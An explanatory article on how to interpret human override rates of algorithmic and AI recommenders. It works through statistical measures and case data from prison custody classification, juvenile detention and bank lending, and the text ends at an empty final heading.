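# How much should people overrule an AI recommender? Setting upper and lower limits on human overrides

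## What an override rate measures and what it hides

In many workplaces, a computer program recommends a decision and a person makes it. A loan officer can refuse a loan because of a low credit score or grant it anyway, and a caseworker can confirm or change the security level that a risk score recommends for a new prisoner. Any score, statistical model or AI assistant used this way is a recommender. The program is meant to make decisions more consistent, and the person is meant to catch its mistakes. It is hard to tell from outside whether the person does, and the easiest figure to collect is how often staff overrule the recommender.

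Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed 240 people real used-car listings from a German site, with photographs, specifications and an asking price. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had already labelled each price "reasonable" or "overpriced", and the participant then chose between the same two labels. Three automotive experts had determined the correct labels beforehand, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right about 75 percent of them. Participants went against the AI in 30.5 percent of their decisions.

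An override is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations the person could have overridden. If the rules forbid staff to change some recommendations, including those in the denominator understates the rate.

It matters even more whether the override rate is calculated over all cases or only those where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake headlines. People's first judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In disagreements where the AI was right (21 percent of all cases), people switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time. In disagreements where the AI was wrong (13 percent of all cases), they kept their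 own answer 80 percent of the time. These figures imply that people overrode the AI in roughly 24 percent of all cases, but in roughly 70 percent of the cases where they had initially disagreed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue for counting only the disagreements, since a person who would have given the same answer anyway is not relying on the AI. That is sound in a laboratory, but most organisations never record what staff thought before they saw the AI's recommendation, so they have to divide by all recommendations.

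An organisation that counts overrides may also set a normal range for them, called an override band. A written standard for prisons and detention centres, for example, sets the band at 5 to 15 percent. The lower limit is meant to catch rubber-stamping, since staff who almost never disagree with the program may not be checking its output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

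The upper limit is meant to catch two problems that need opposite remedies. The recommender may be poor, in which case the organisation should repair or withdraw it, or it may be good and staff may be rejecting sound advice, in which case the organisation should address the overrides. The EDPS, in its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), lists override frequency among the indicators worth tracking and leans towards the first explanation. It says that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly is deficiently designed and should not be used until it is fixed. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), allows for the second explanation. It warns that human intervention can worsen an automated system's results because some people accept suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

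### Four outcomes

To tell these situations apart, it helps to know whether each recommendation was right as well as whether the person followed it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) build a framework on these two questions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They object that studies keep conflating how much people rely on a recommender with how good the resulting decisions are. A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or override it, which gives four outcomes. The percentages in the table are shares of all decisions in the used-car experiment.

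| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Correct acceptance: 54.2% | Wrong acceptance: 15.3% |
| Person overrides it | Wrong override: 20.8% | Correct override: 9.7% |

The override rate is the sum of the bottom row, so it doesn't distinguish correct overrides from wrong ones. A correct override replaces a bad recommendation with a good decision, and a wrong override does the reverse. In this experiment, wrong overrides were more than twice as common as correct ones. Participants were right in 63.9 percent of cases, but would have been right in 75 percent if they had accepted every label.

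Two well-known habits contribute to the errors in the cells marked "wrong". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, produces wrong acceptances. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, produces wrong overrides. A single decision is not enough to identify either habit. Someone who accepts a bad recommendation, for example, may have checked it carefully and still missed the fault.

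Sometimes a person overrides the recommender correctly because they reason better from the same file. Often they have private information, meaning relevant facts that the recommender lacks. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claimant whose hardship appears in no document. A caseworker who has met the claimant knows about the hardship, which is missing from the input of a program that reads only the documents.

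Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but the reviewers point out that this figure cannot show whether the agreement was appropriate. It also cannot show whether anyone relied on the AI, because two competent judges of the same case will often reach the same answer independently. A low override rate can therefore mean that people deferred too much to the AI or that they would have reached the same answers without it. Twenty of the 22 experiments dealt with this problem by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice.

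The table assumes that there are only two possible decisions, so rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. When staff choose among five security levels or set the size of a loan, they can rightly reject a bad recommendation and still make another bad decision. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their categories would need adjusting for such cases.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

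Suppose a recommender handles 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Two reviewers check the same cases. Reviewer A overrides 500 of the wrong recommendations and 90 correct ones. Reviewer B overrides 100 of the wrong recommendations and 490 correct ones.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong overrides | 0 | 90 | 490 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
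| Recommender's errors left standing | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |
| Final errors | 1,000 (10%) | 590 (5.9%) | 1,390 (13.9%) |

Both reviewers override 590 recommendations, or 5.9 percent. (A's final error rate is also 5.9 percent, but only because A happens to catch exactly half the errors.) Compared with having no reviewer, A reduces the organisation's mistakes by about two-fifths, while B increases them by more than a third. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two reviewers interchangeable, and any band set on that rate would treat them the same.

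The reason is a line of arithmetic:

final errors = recommender's errors − correct overrides + wrong overrides

The override rate counts correct and wrong overrides together, but the quality of the decisions depends on the difference between the number of correct overrides and the number of wrong ones. 590 overrides could leave anywhere from 410 errors, if every override were correct, to 1,590, if every one were wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues give a smaller example, in which seven of ten recommendations are right and a person accepts seven. The person's accuracy could be 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, depending on which seven they accept.

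B can distinguish bad recommendations from good ones somewhat, overriding one in ten of the wrong recommendations and only about one in eighteen of the right ones. Someone who overrode 590 cases at random could expect to catch 59 errors and overturn 531 good recommendations, finishing with 1,472 errors, a little worse than B. But because good recommendations outnumber bad ones nine to one, B's overrides still introduce more errors than they correct. The pooled data of Berger and colleagues show the same pattern. People resisted wrong advice 80 percent of the time, yet their wrong overrides outnumbered their correct ones because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

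A change in the override rate is as hard to interpret as its level. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw only the AI's overall label. Others also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. The fuller display lowered the override rate from 35.1 to 25.9 percent and raised final accuracy from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. But the participants who saw it were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They caught 35.4 percent of them, compared with 43.8 percent in the other group, although Mishra and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of that difference. They agreed with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right. With a worse recommender, the same display could have lowered accuracy.

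### What else one has to know

The first missing number is the recommender's own error rate. Without it, we can't tell whether an override rate is too high or too low. If the override rate is still 5.9 percent and the recommender is wrong in only 100 of the 10,000 cases, at least 490 of the 590 overrides must be wrong. If the recommender is wrong in 3,000 cases, at least 2,410 errors go through because staff intervene far too little.

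If people override more than twice as many recommendations as the recommender gets wrong, their wrong overrides must outnumber their correct ones, because each correct override requires an error to correct. Schoeffer and colleagues derive this as a general result. For example, if a recommender is right 90 percent of the time, people who override more than 20 percent of its advice cannot end up more accurate than the recommender alone. Below that point, the outcome depends on which recommendations they override.

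So the second thing to find out is the share of overrides that are correct, which is 85 percent for A and 17 percent for B. If all mistakes count equally, a reviewer improves on the recommender when more than half of the overrides are correct, and the organisation would do better without a reviewer whose share is below half. Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 for the worst result possible at a given override rate to 1 for the best. When overrides are fewer than the recommender's errors, as they are here, the score equals the share of overrides that are correct.

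The share of overrides that are correct can make a reviewer look better than they are. A reviewer who makes a single override all year, and is right, scores 100% but has caught only one error, however many the recommender made. The share should therefore be reported with the override rate and the error rate. Together, the three figures are enough to fill in every cell of the four-outcome table.

A small sample can also make people look better at overriding than they are. Suppose someone who cannot tell good advice from bad receives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and overrides three at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person will beat the recommender about 18 percent of the time. A few correct overrides in one month are therefore weak evidence of skill.

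Finding the share means establishing the right decision in each case, which takes much more work than counting overrides. The car researchers had three experts to do it. An organisation can at least log each override and the reasons for it, as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects in its audit guidance *Human review*. The ICO also warns that reviewers can introduce errors that would not otherwise have existed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate is not in itself good oversight, and calls for reviews of individual cases alongside the figures. Such reviews need to include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because any errors that reviewers missed are among the accepted ones.

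The third thing is how much harm each kind of mistake does. So far every error has counted the same, but in practice missing an error may be far worse than spoiling a good recommendation, or far less bad. B catches 100 errors but introduces 490 new ones, so B is worth having only if missing an error does more than 4.9 times as much harm as spoiling a good recommendation. A is worth having unless spoiling a good recommendation does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as missing an error. A is better than B however the two mistakes are weighted, because A catches more errors and spoils fewer good recommendations. But whether a reviewer like B is better than none depends on the consequences of each mistake, which a count of overrides doesn't measure.

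Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around tasks such as reading radar screens, keeps skill and caution apart here. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of errors that the checker corrects and F the share of sound items that the checker wrongly changes. Skill is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

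where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A, with H at 50 percent and F at 1 percent, scores about 2.3. B scores about 0.3, where zero means no ability to tell errors from sound advice. How suspicious a checker should be is a separate matter, and the best threshold depends on what misses and false alarms cost. The work adds a warning for anyone designing a test: scoring people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, because a person can catch every error by objecting to everything.

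Guo and colleagues include the losses from errors in their definition of reliance. They object to labelling every accepted error "over-reliance". B, for example, does worse than the machine alone, entirely because of B's overrides. Yet under the usual label B trusts the machine too much, because 900 of B's 1,390 final errors are bad recommendations that B accepted. Guo and colleagues instead compare what an ideally rational person could have achieved with the same information to what that person could have achieved if they had to follow the AI at the same rate as the reviewer. The difference is the loss from relying too much or too little. Any further loss comes from choosing the wrong cases to override.

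This can be applied loosely to the example by assuming that all mistakes are equally serious and that the files contain enough information to expose every error. An ideal reviewer would then make 1,000 overrides and leave no errors. Limited to 590 overrides, the ideal reviewer would leave 410 errors. Overriding too seldom therefore accounts for 410 errors for both A and B, and poor selection of cases adds another 180 for A and 980 for B. An instruction to override more often is meant to reduce the 410. It would probably make B's results worse, because five in six of B's overrides are mistakes.

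## Prisons and detention centres: a written band of 5 to 15 percent

The clearest written override band comes from American prisons. When someone enters a state prison, a classification officer fills in a form that scores factors such as the current offence, past convictions, escapes, violence in custody and age. The total corresponds to a custody level, usually minimum, medium, close or maximum, which determines what kind of prison the person goes to and how closely staff supervise them. Officers score people again at least once a year, giving more weight to recent behaviour. The form is the recommender, and an officer who thinks the level is wrong can recommend another.

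*Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide funded by the National Institute of Corrections (NIC) in the US Department of Justice, gives a "general standard" that officers should use discretionary overrides to set the custody levels of 5 to 15 percent of a prison population. About half of these overrides should move people below their scored level and half above it.

They give a reason for each limit. Too many overrides undermine the consistency that prisons adopted scoring to achieve. From the 1970s onwards, American courts had objected to older methods that left the decision to staff impressions. Too few overrides suggest that officers aren't using their professional judgement, which leaves some people at the wrong level.

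Hardyman and Austin don't explain the even split. One possible reason is that a well-set scale should err in both directions, so if nearly all overrides go one way, either the cut-off scores are wrong or staff are applying a stricter or looser policy than the written one. But an even split isn't right in every prison, because if a form systematically scores people too high, good officers will mostly move them down.

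The band applies only to discretionary overrides, where an officer weighs something about the individual that the form leaves out. For example, an officer might lower someone's level because they behaved exceptionally well during an earlier sentence. The guide also describes non-discretionary overrides, which many prison systems call mandatory. A department may bar anyone with more than two years left to serve from minimum security, whatever their score. Because the officer has no choice in such cases, a large number of mandatory overrides doesn't show that anyone is checking the score's recommendations.

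### Where the figures come from

Hardyman and Austin cite no study or data for the 5 percent, the 15 percent or the even split. The same range appears in an earlier brief, the National Institute of Corrections' *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment*. The 2021 guide draws on two decades of work with state and local agencies, and the band is best understood as a rule of thumb from that experience. It doesn't come from a calculation based on error rates and the harm mistakes cause, which an organisation could use to set its own limits.

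Another standard in the same guide shows how rough the lower limit is. A form counts as reliable if several officers who rescore 25 to 50 cases agree on the custody level at least 90 percent of the time. Two officers using a reliable form can therefore disagree about one person in ten before any overrides. At an override rate of 5 percent, overrides could be changing fewer placements than the choice of who fills in the form.

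The band is more useful for spotting rates far outside it, though someone still has to find out why they are there. Hardyman, Austin and Tulloch (2002), in *Revalidating External Prison Classification Systems*, described work with ten states that were reviewing their scoring. In Wisconsin, half of all prisoners were at a custody level that differed from their scored risk, and 633 people who scored as high risk were in minimum custody. The form was a poor recommender because it was dominated by two items, the severity of the offence and the structure of the sentence, and neither was correlated with behaviour in prison.

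Staff in Rhode Island overrode 46.8 percent of first classifications and 41.7 percent of later ones. The scores were unreliable, but staff also seem to have been more cautious than the department's criteria. The state had a separate process for moving men with sentences under six months to minimum security. When the reviewers tested written criteria for this process on 145 men, 72 percent qualified for an immediate move, while staff thought only 49.3 percent should go. The minimum-security prison had 70 to 100 empty beds, while the medium-security prisons were crowded. The reviewers advised the state to restrict discretionary overrides, retrain staff and revise its disciplinary code.

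### Upper limits alone, and what to divide by

Some authorities set only an upper limit. The Texas Commission on Jail Standards' *Classification Audit Worksheet* has the auditor count the overrides and mark the rate acceptable if it is below 15 percent of the population and unacceptable if it is above. A jail where officers never override the form would pass every month. The worksheet also has no space for an override's direction or reason, so a jail that only overrides upward looks the same as one that overrides in both directions.

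Juvenile detention also has a limit of this kind, with a more carefully defined denominator. *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006) is a guide written for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, which since 1993 has funded efforts to reduce unnecessary detention of children. When police bring a young person to a detention centre, an intake officer adds up points for the offence, previous arrests, probation status and similar facts. A high total makes the young person eligible for secure detention, a low total means release, and in many places a middle range leads to alternatives such as home detention. The score covers the risks of a new offence before the case is decided and of failure to appear in court.

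The score deliberately leaves out the danger that young people pose to themselves. An officer may see that a boy with a low score is drunk, disoriented or suicidal, and override the score to detain him for his own protection. The officer is then using private information in the sense described above. But Steinhart warns that staff have often abused this reason to lock up healthy children with attentive families "for their own good". The override log would show the same entry for the justified overrides and the abusive ones.

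Steinhart suggests a target such as 15 percent for overrides that detain a young person whose score calls for release. The denominator is the number of young people who qualify for release, and he warns that dividing by all referrals understates the rate. Suppose that police refer 1,000 young people to a centre and staff make these decisions:

| Score recommends | Young people | Overrides | Override rate |
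|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 600 | 120 detained | 20% |
| Detention | 400 | 20 released | 5% |
| Either | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

Staff detain 120 of the 600 people recommended for release, or 20 percent, which is well above the target. If the centre instead divides those 120 detentions by all 1,000 referrals, it gets 12 percent and appears to comply. Adding the overrides that released people with high scores brings the figure to 14 percent, which still appears to comply. The 400 people with high scores don't belong in the denominator, because they were never recommended for release.

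The error also grows as the cases become more serious. If only 150 of the 1,000 qualified for release, staff could detain every one of them and still report an override rate of no more than 15 percent. Two centres whose staff behave identically can report very different rates if one receives more serious cases.

Override rates can also be so high that the denominator matters little. Juvenile intake in Nebraska had a rate of 45 percent, three times the suggested target.

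### New Mexico: above, inside and below the band

In New Mexico's prisons, the override rate depends greatly on which overrides are counted. Severson (2024), in *Snapshot Analysis of The New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population in February 2024*, compared the level each prisoner scored, from I (least restrictive) to IV (most restrictive), with the level where the department placed them. The state uses one form for new prisoners and another for those it reclassifies.

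| Custody level | New prisoners: scored | New prisoners: placed | Reclassified: scored | Reclassified: placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 447 | 30 | 1,610 | 164 |
| II | 208 | 350 | 821 | 1,103 |
| III | 30 | 288 | 693 | 1,824 |
| IV | 3 | 20 | 275 | 307 |

About two-thirds of new prisoners scored at Level I, but only 4 percent were held at that level. No new prisoner was held below their scored level. Among reclassified prisoners, 57 were held below their scored level and more than 1,900 above it.

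Nearly all of these changes were mandatory. Subtracting them leaves the discretionary overrides that the NIC band is about:

| | New prisoners | Reclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 688 | 3,399 |
| All overrides | 520 (76%) | 1,965 (58%) |
| Mandatory overrides | 480 | 1,893 |
| Discretionary overrides | 40 | 72 |
| Discretionary, as a share of all prisoners | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Discretionary, as a share of those without a mandatory override | 19.2% | 4.8% |

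Under Hardyman and Austin's definition of the band, which counts only officers' own overrides, New Mexico's rate was just above the lower limit for new prisoners and well below it for the rest. Counting every override would put the state at four or five times the upper limit. If the denominator leaves out people with a mandatory override, whose level officers couldn't change, the rate of officers' own overrides for new prisoners rises to 19.2 percent, which is above the upper limit.

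These figures rely on the department labelling its overrides correctly, which it may not always have done. Severson, Guerin and colleagues (2024), in *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study*, analysed about 27,400 overrides for people admitted from 2015 to 2021. The department had classed 93 percent of the overrides as mandatory, leaving about 1,900 that were not. By policy, a mandatory override can only move someone up, yet more than 4,200 of the overrides moved someone down.

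New Mexico's high total came mostly from overrides that the department's rules required, not from officers distrusting the form, so telling officers to override less would have had almost no effect. Among people who scored at Level I, the most common reason for a mandatory override was a medical or mental health restriction, because some of the less secure prisons lacked the necessary care. One officer told the researchers about a man who couldn't go to a lower level because he used insulin. Among people who scored at Level II, the most common reason was a felony detainer, a notice that another authority wants the person held on a serious charge. Severson and colleagues recommended that the department drop both kinds of override and provide care at the lower levels.

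This problem had already existed for years alongside an acceptable discretionary rate. *Inmate Classification* (2020), by the state's Legislative Finance Committee, reviewed decisions from 2014 to 2016. Discretionary overrides made up 8 percent of classifications, which is within the band, and 57 percent of those overrides were upwards and 39 percent downwards. But another 27 percent of classifications had mandatory overrides, and a further 23 percent departed from the score, almost always upwards, with no recorded override or other justification. A manager who looked only at the discretionary rate would have seen nothing wrong, although nearly 60 percent of classifications either had an override or didn't match the score.

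The Legislative Finance Committee applied the 5 to 15 percent standard to mandatory overrides as well, which the NIC guide doesn't do. It also took the high override rate as a sign that staff had limited confidence in the form. But the rules required staff to make the mandatory overrides, so those are weak evidence of limited confidence, though the unexplained departures may reflect it. The committee's criticism of the rules is stronger. New Mexico had 16 grounds for a mandatory override, compared with six in California and four in Colorado. Several were supposed to prevent escapes, but the department had reported only one escape since the 2009 fiscal year. Another common ground, a missing police or presentence report, wasn't on the department's published forms.

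Placing people above their scored level cost the state up to $28 million a year, by the committee's estimate. It also kept them from programmes that are easier to join in less secure prisons. But the department had reasons for caution. In 1999 a prisoner killed a guard at a medium-security prison in Santa Rosa, and an independent investigation found that placing high-risk prisoners at too low a level was a main cause of the violence there. The state adopted the scoring system afterwards to prevent a repeat.

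So many overrides also made it harder to find out whether the form worked. Severson and colleagues wanted to test it on people who had been placed where their score put them, so they had to exclude 52 percent of first classifications and 42 percent of later ones because of overrides. The form did need work, but fixing it would have changed fewer placements than removing the overrides. When Severson rescored the new male prisoners on a revised form, 28 percent scored at a different level. If the department then placed everyone by the revised score, with no overrides, 88 percent would move. The New Mexico Corrections Department (2001) now lists the validation study as a reference in its classification policy, which it revised in May 2025.

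### Do these overrides improve outcomes?

These rates don't show whether the overrides were correct. The New Mexico researchers came closer to an answer by counting how often people broke prison rules in the six months after each classification. The table gives the average number of violations per person, with figures in bold for people whose placement matched their score.

| Scored level | Placed at I | Placed at II | Placed at III | Placed at IV |
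|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | **0.94** | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| II | 1.17 | **2.41** | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| III | – | 1.48 | **2.87** | 0.72 |
| IV | – | – | 2.10 | **2.20** |

People who scored at Level I but were placed at Level II averaged 0.56 violations, while those who scored at Level II and were placed there averaged 2.41. For every upward move in the table, the people moved up averaged fewer violations than those who had scored at the higher level, which suggests that the score was a better guide to behaviour than the placement. Severson and colleagues conclude that people moved up by mandatory overrides behaved more like others with their score than like those at their new level.

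They also point out that stricter custody can itself reduce misconduct, because people have less freedom to move around and meet others. This matters when comparing people with the same score in different prisons. The drop from 0.94 to 0.56 might mean that Level II prevented some violations. It might also reflect who was moved, since women and older prisoners were more likely than others to be moved up, and older prisoners tend to break fewer rules. But stricter custody can't easily explain the gap between 0.56 and 2.41, because both groups were at Level II. The people moved up were easier to manage than their new neighbours, whether or not the move helped anyone.

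The downward overrides look better. People who scored at Level III but went to Level II averaged 1.48 violations, about half as many as those who stayed at Level III and fewer than people whose scores put them at Level II. Looser custody should, if anything, have given them more opportunity to misbehave. Most likely, officers knew something about these people that the form did not cover. However, the figures cover all rule-breaking, so a prison would want to check serious violence separately before moving more people down.

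The results of two studies of people supervised in the community seem to conflict on whether overrides help. Cohen and colleagues (2020) examined federal supervision in the United States, where an officer can change the risk level that a score assigns. They found that the levels after overrides did not predict reoffending better than the original ones. A study of parole in Georgia instead measured how overrides affected reoffending, and found that upward overrides reduced it while downward ones had no significant effect.

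Both results can be true because a higher risk level usually brings stricter supervision, which may reduce reoffending even when the original score was right. Suppose that 1,000 people score as moderate risk and 30 percent of them would reoffend under ordinary supervision. Officers raise 100 of them to high risk, and the stricter supervision cuts their reoffending by a fifth. The table compares the results when officers choose the 100 at random and when they can tell who is riskier.

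| | Officers choose at random | Officers choose riskier people |
|---|---|---|
| Would have reoffended, of the 100 raised | 30 | 40 |
| Did reoffend, of the 100 raised | 24 | 32 |
| Reoffending prevented | 6 | 8 |
| Reoffending rate among the 900 left at moderate | 30% | 28.9% |

In the first case the officers have no insight, but their overrides prevent six people from reoffending. The overrides also make the predictions worse. The people now labelled high risk reoffend at a rate of 24 percent, compared with 30 percent among those still labelled moderate. An analyst who tested only the predictions would call the overrides useless and miss their effect on reoffending.

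In the second case the officers are good judges of risk. Without stricter supervision, 40 percent of the people they picked would have reoffended, compared with 28.9 percent of the rest. Stricter supervision narrows the gap to about three percentage points, so a test of prediction alone would underestimate the officers' skill.

A finding that upward overrides reduce reoffending does not therefore show that officers have good judgement. In the first case, the department could have got the same benefit by choosing people at random. A fairer test would compare the officers' choices with an equal number of people whose scores fell just below the cut-off, giving both groups the same stricter supervision. Officers whose choices prevented more reoffending would be adding something the score lacks. In similar comparisons, most judges who override pretrial scores have done worse than the scores.

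In Georgia, downward overrides had no significant effect on reoffending, but they may still have had some effect, particularly if officers made few of them. If relaxing supervision did leave reoffending unchanged, those overrides were worth making, because they freed officers' time and left people under fewer restrictions. They could be worthwhile even if the officers who made them predicted reoffending no better than the score did.

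## Bank lending: override limits and experiments with loan officers

Banks can judge an override more directly than prisons can, because a loan either makes money or loses it. A scoring model combines facts such as income, debts and repayment history into a score that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank then picks a cutoff, which amounts to a recommendation to lend to everyone above it and refuse everyone below.

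A loan officer makes a high-side override by refusing an applicant who passed. This is the stricter kind of override, like moving a prisoner above the scored level. Lending to an applicant who failed is a low-side override, which is more lenient.

Banks track low-side and high-side overrides separately because mistakes in each have different causes and consequences. A bad low-side override costs the bank part of the money it lent, and officers may be tempted to make one to meet a sales target or help a friend. A bad high-side override turns away a good customer, perhaps because the officer is too cautious or prejudiced. The bank also learns much less about its high-side mistakes, because it can follow the payments on every low-side loan but never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

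The costs of the two mistakes determine where the cutoff should go. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $5,000. If p is the chance of default, the bank breaks even when

(1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $5,000

which gives p = 1/6, or about 16.7 percent. The cutoff belongs at the score where one applicant in six would default. An officer should lend below it only if they know something that brings the applicant's risk under one in six, and refuse above it only if they know something that takes the risk over one in six.

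It is easy to judge low-side loans by the wrong standard. Here is how they might look at this bank:

| Loans | Default rate | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| All loans to applicants above the cutoff | 6% | $640 |
| Loans to everyone just below the cutoff, if the bank made them | 22% | −$320 |
| Loans just below the cutoff that officers chose to make | 15% | $100 |

The officers' low-side loans default two and a half times as often as the bank's other loans, but the loans are still profitable because the officers picked the better applicants from a risky group. If their picks had defaulted at 18 percent, the officers would still have been choosing better than chance, but the bank would have lost $80 per loan. The 22 percent is the hardest figure to find because the bank normally refuses most of these applicants. The bank has to estimate the rate from older loans or from applicants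 just above the cutoff, or lend to a few people at random.

### The 10 percent rule and the official guidance

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told managers in Bulletin 1997-24 to review reports on how overrides perform (OCC, 1997). Its examiners had found scoring models being used inconsistently, and the bulletin listed "excessive overrides" as an example. The bulletin itself did not say what percentage of overrides would be excessive.

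Bankers nevertheless came to believe there was a limit. Compliance Action (1999), a trade newsletter, answered a reader who had heard that examiners would look for discrimination if a lender overrode more than 10 percent of its scores. The newsletter confirmed that this was the "word on the street", at least for the OCC, but said the figure wasn't in the examination procedures and could change at any time. It advised banks to start their own audit at 5 percent or less. Like the prison band, the 10 percent figure came without a supporting calculation.

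The same newsletter suggested checking whether low-side loans made up a disproportionate share of the loans in collection. If they did, the bank would have "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". The bank in the table would fail this test even though its officers were making it money. A better test compares low-side loans with the break-even rate.

The newsletter's concern about discrimination is better founded. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, and the 1997 bulletin warned about scores built on characteristics that might discriminate. But overrides can introduce discrimination even when the score is fair. Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with similar finances fall just below a cutoff, and officers make exceptions for 150 of the white applicants and 50 of the Black ones. The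 low-side rate is 10 percent, and the whole disparity comes from the officers. Lowering the limit to 5 percent wouldn't necessarily help, because officers could give all 100 exceptions to white applicants. The bank has to compare how often each group receives exceptions, and Compliance Action recommended looking for patterns by branch and by officer.

In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on models of all kinds. It treated overrides as a sign that the model had limitations, whereas the 1997 bulletin had treated excessive overrides as misuse of the model. Under the 2011 guidance, if staff overrode a model often, or if their overrides consistently improved its results, the model probably needed revising.

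In April 2026 the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) rescinded both the 1997 bulletin, including its detailed appendix, and the OCC's version of the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve replaced its version at the same time with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models may also need it. The OCC says the new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

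In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*), so an unusual override rate is now less likely to attract attention by itself. In November the OCC published a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence". According to Newsroom America (2026), the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applies regardless of the guidance on models.

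European rules are more specific, but they concern a different decision, how to grade borrowers by risk. Large banks in the European Union may use their own models to assign these grades, which help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. An override that improves a borrower's grade can therefore save the bank money even if the bank makes no new loan. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override the model and who approves the overrides. They must also analyse how borrowers with overridden grades perform, including separately for each person responsible for the overrides.

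The European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk require each bank to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and to act if staff exceed it. Banks choose the maximum themselves, and the guidelines don't require a minimum rate.

### Replacing officers, and giving them more freedom

Two large experiments seem to disagree about whether human judgement improves lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. The company randomly assigned about 2 million applications to human underwriters or an algorithm, with equal odds. About 140,000 became loans.

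Loans made by people earned a profit of 26.4 percent of the amount lent. The algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2 percent improvement. They were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8 percent, even though the algorithm charged slightly higher interest. Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers projected their remaining payments. But among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full term had ended, the algorithm's profit advantage was almost as large, at 2.5 points.

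The algorithm was fairly simple. Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix that it put each borrower's details into an equation estimated by regression, a standard statistical method. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. Within a tier, a borrower who barely qualified could get the same rate as a much safer one.

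The algorithm and the underwriters in this experiment handled separate applications, so there were no overrides. The algorithm did better than underwriters working without it, but the experiment didn't test whether underwriters would have improved the algorithm's decisions if they could see and change them.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closer to testing that in *Machine + Man*. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers that let them pay after delivery. Its model, a neural network, predicts whether a business will pay on time and recommends how much credit to give it. The researchers randomly chose about half of 428 suppliers and gave them an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended amount. The rest kept the old screen.

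Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation. On average, the amount customers owed differed from the recommended amount by 62 percent, although for a quarter of the loans the two were virtually the same. But many suppliers needed a Credit2B report to approve credit, and some needed a senior manager's consent to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the recommendation in the report, which removed an obstacle to overrides. Credit2B also told suppliers to use the slider for their "expertise and private information". The experiment therefore tested easier overrides together with a reminder of what overrides are for.

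After the slider arrived, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18 percent more among suppliers who had it than among those who didn't. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, but didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of credit that their customers failed to pay on time fell 13 percent more than in the other group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies.

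The benefit may not last, because two months is a short time even for this kind of credit. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the suppliers with the slider already had better customers.

This experiment also shows why a lender has to define an override before counting it. When the recommendation is an amount of money, almost any decision will differ from it slightly. If every difference counted, most of these loans would be overrides, and an ordinary 10 percent limit would be useless. A lender could count only changes above a certain size, but the override rate would then depend on the size it chose.

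### Hard cases and missing facts

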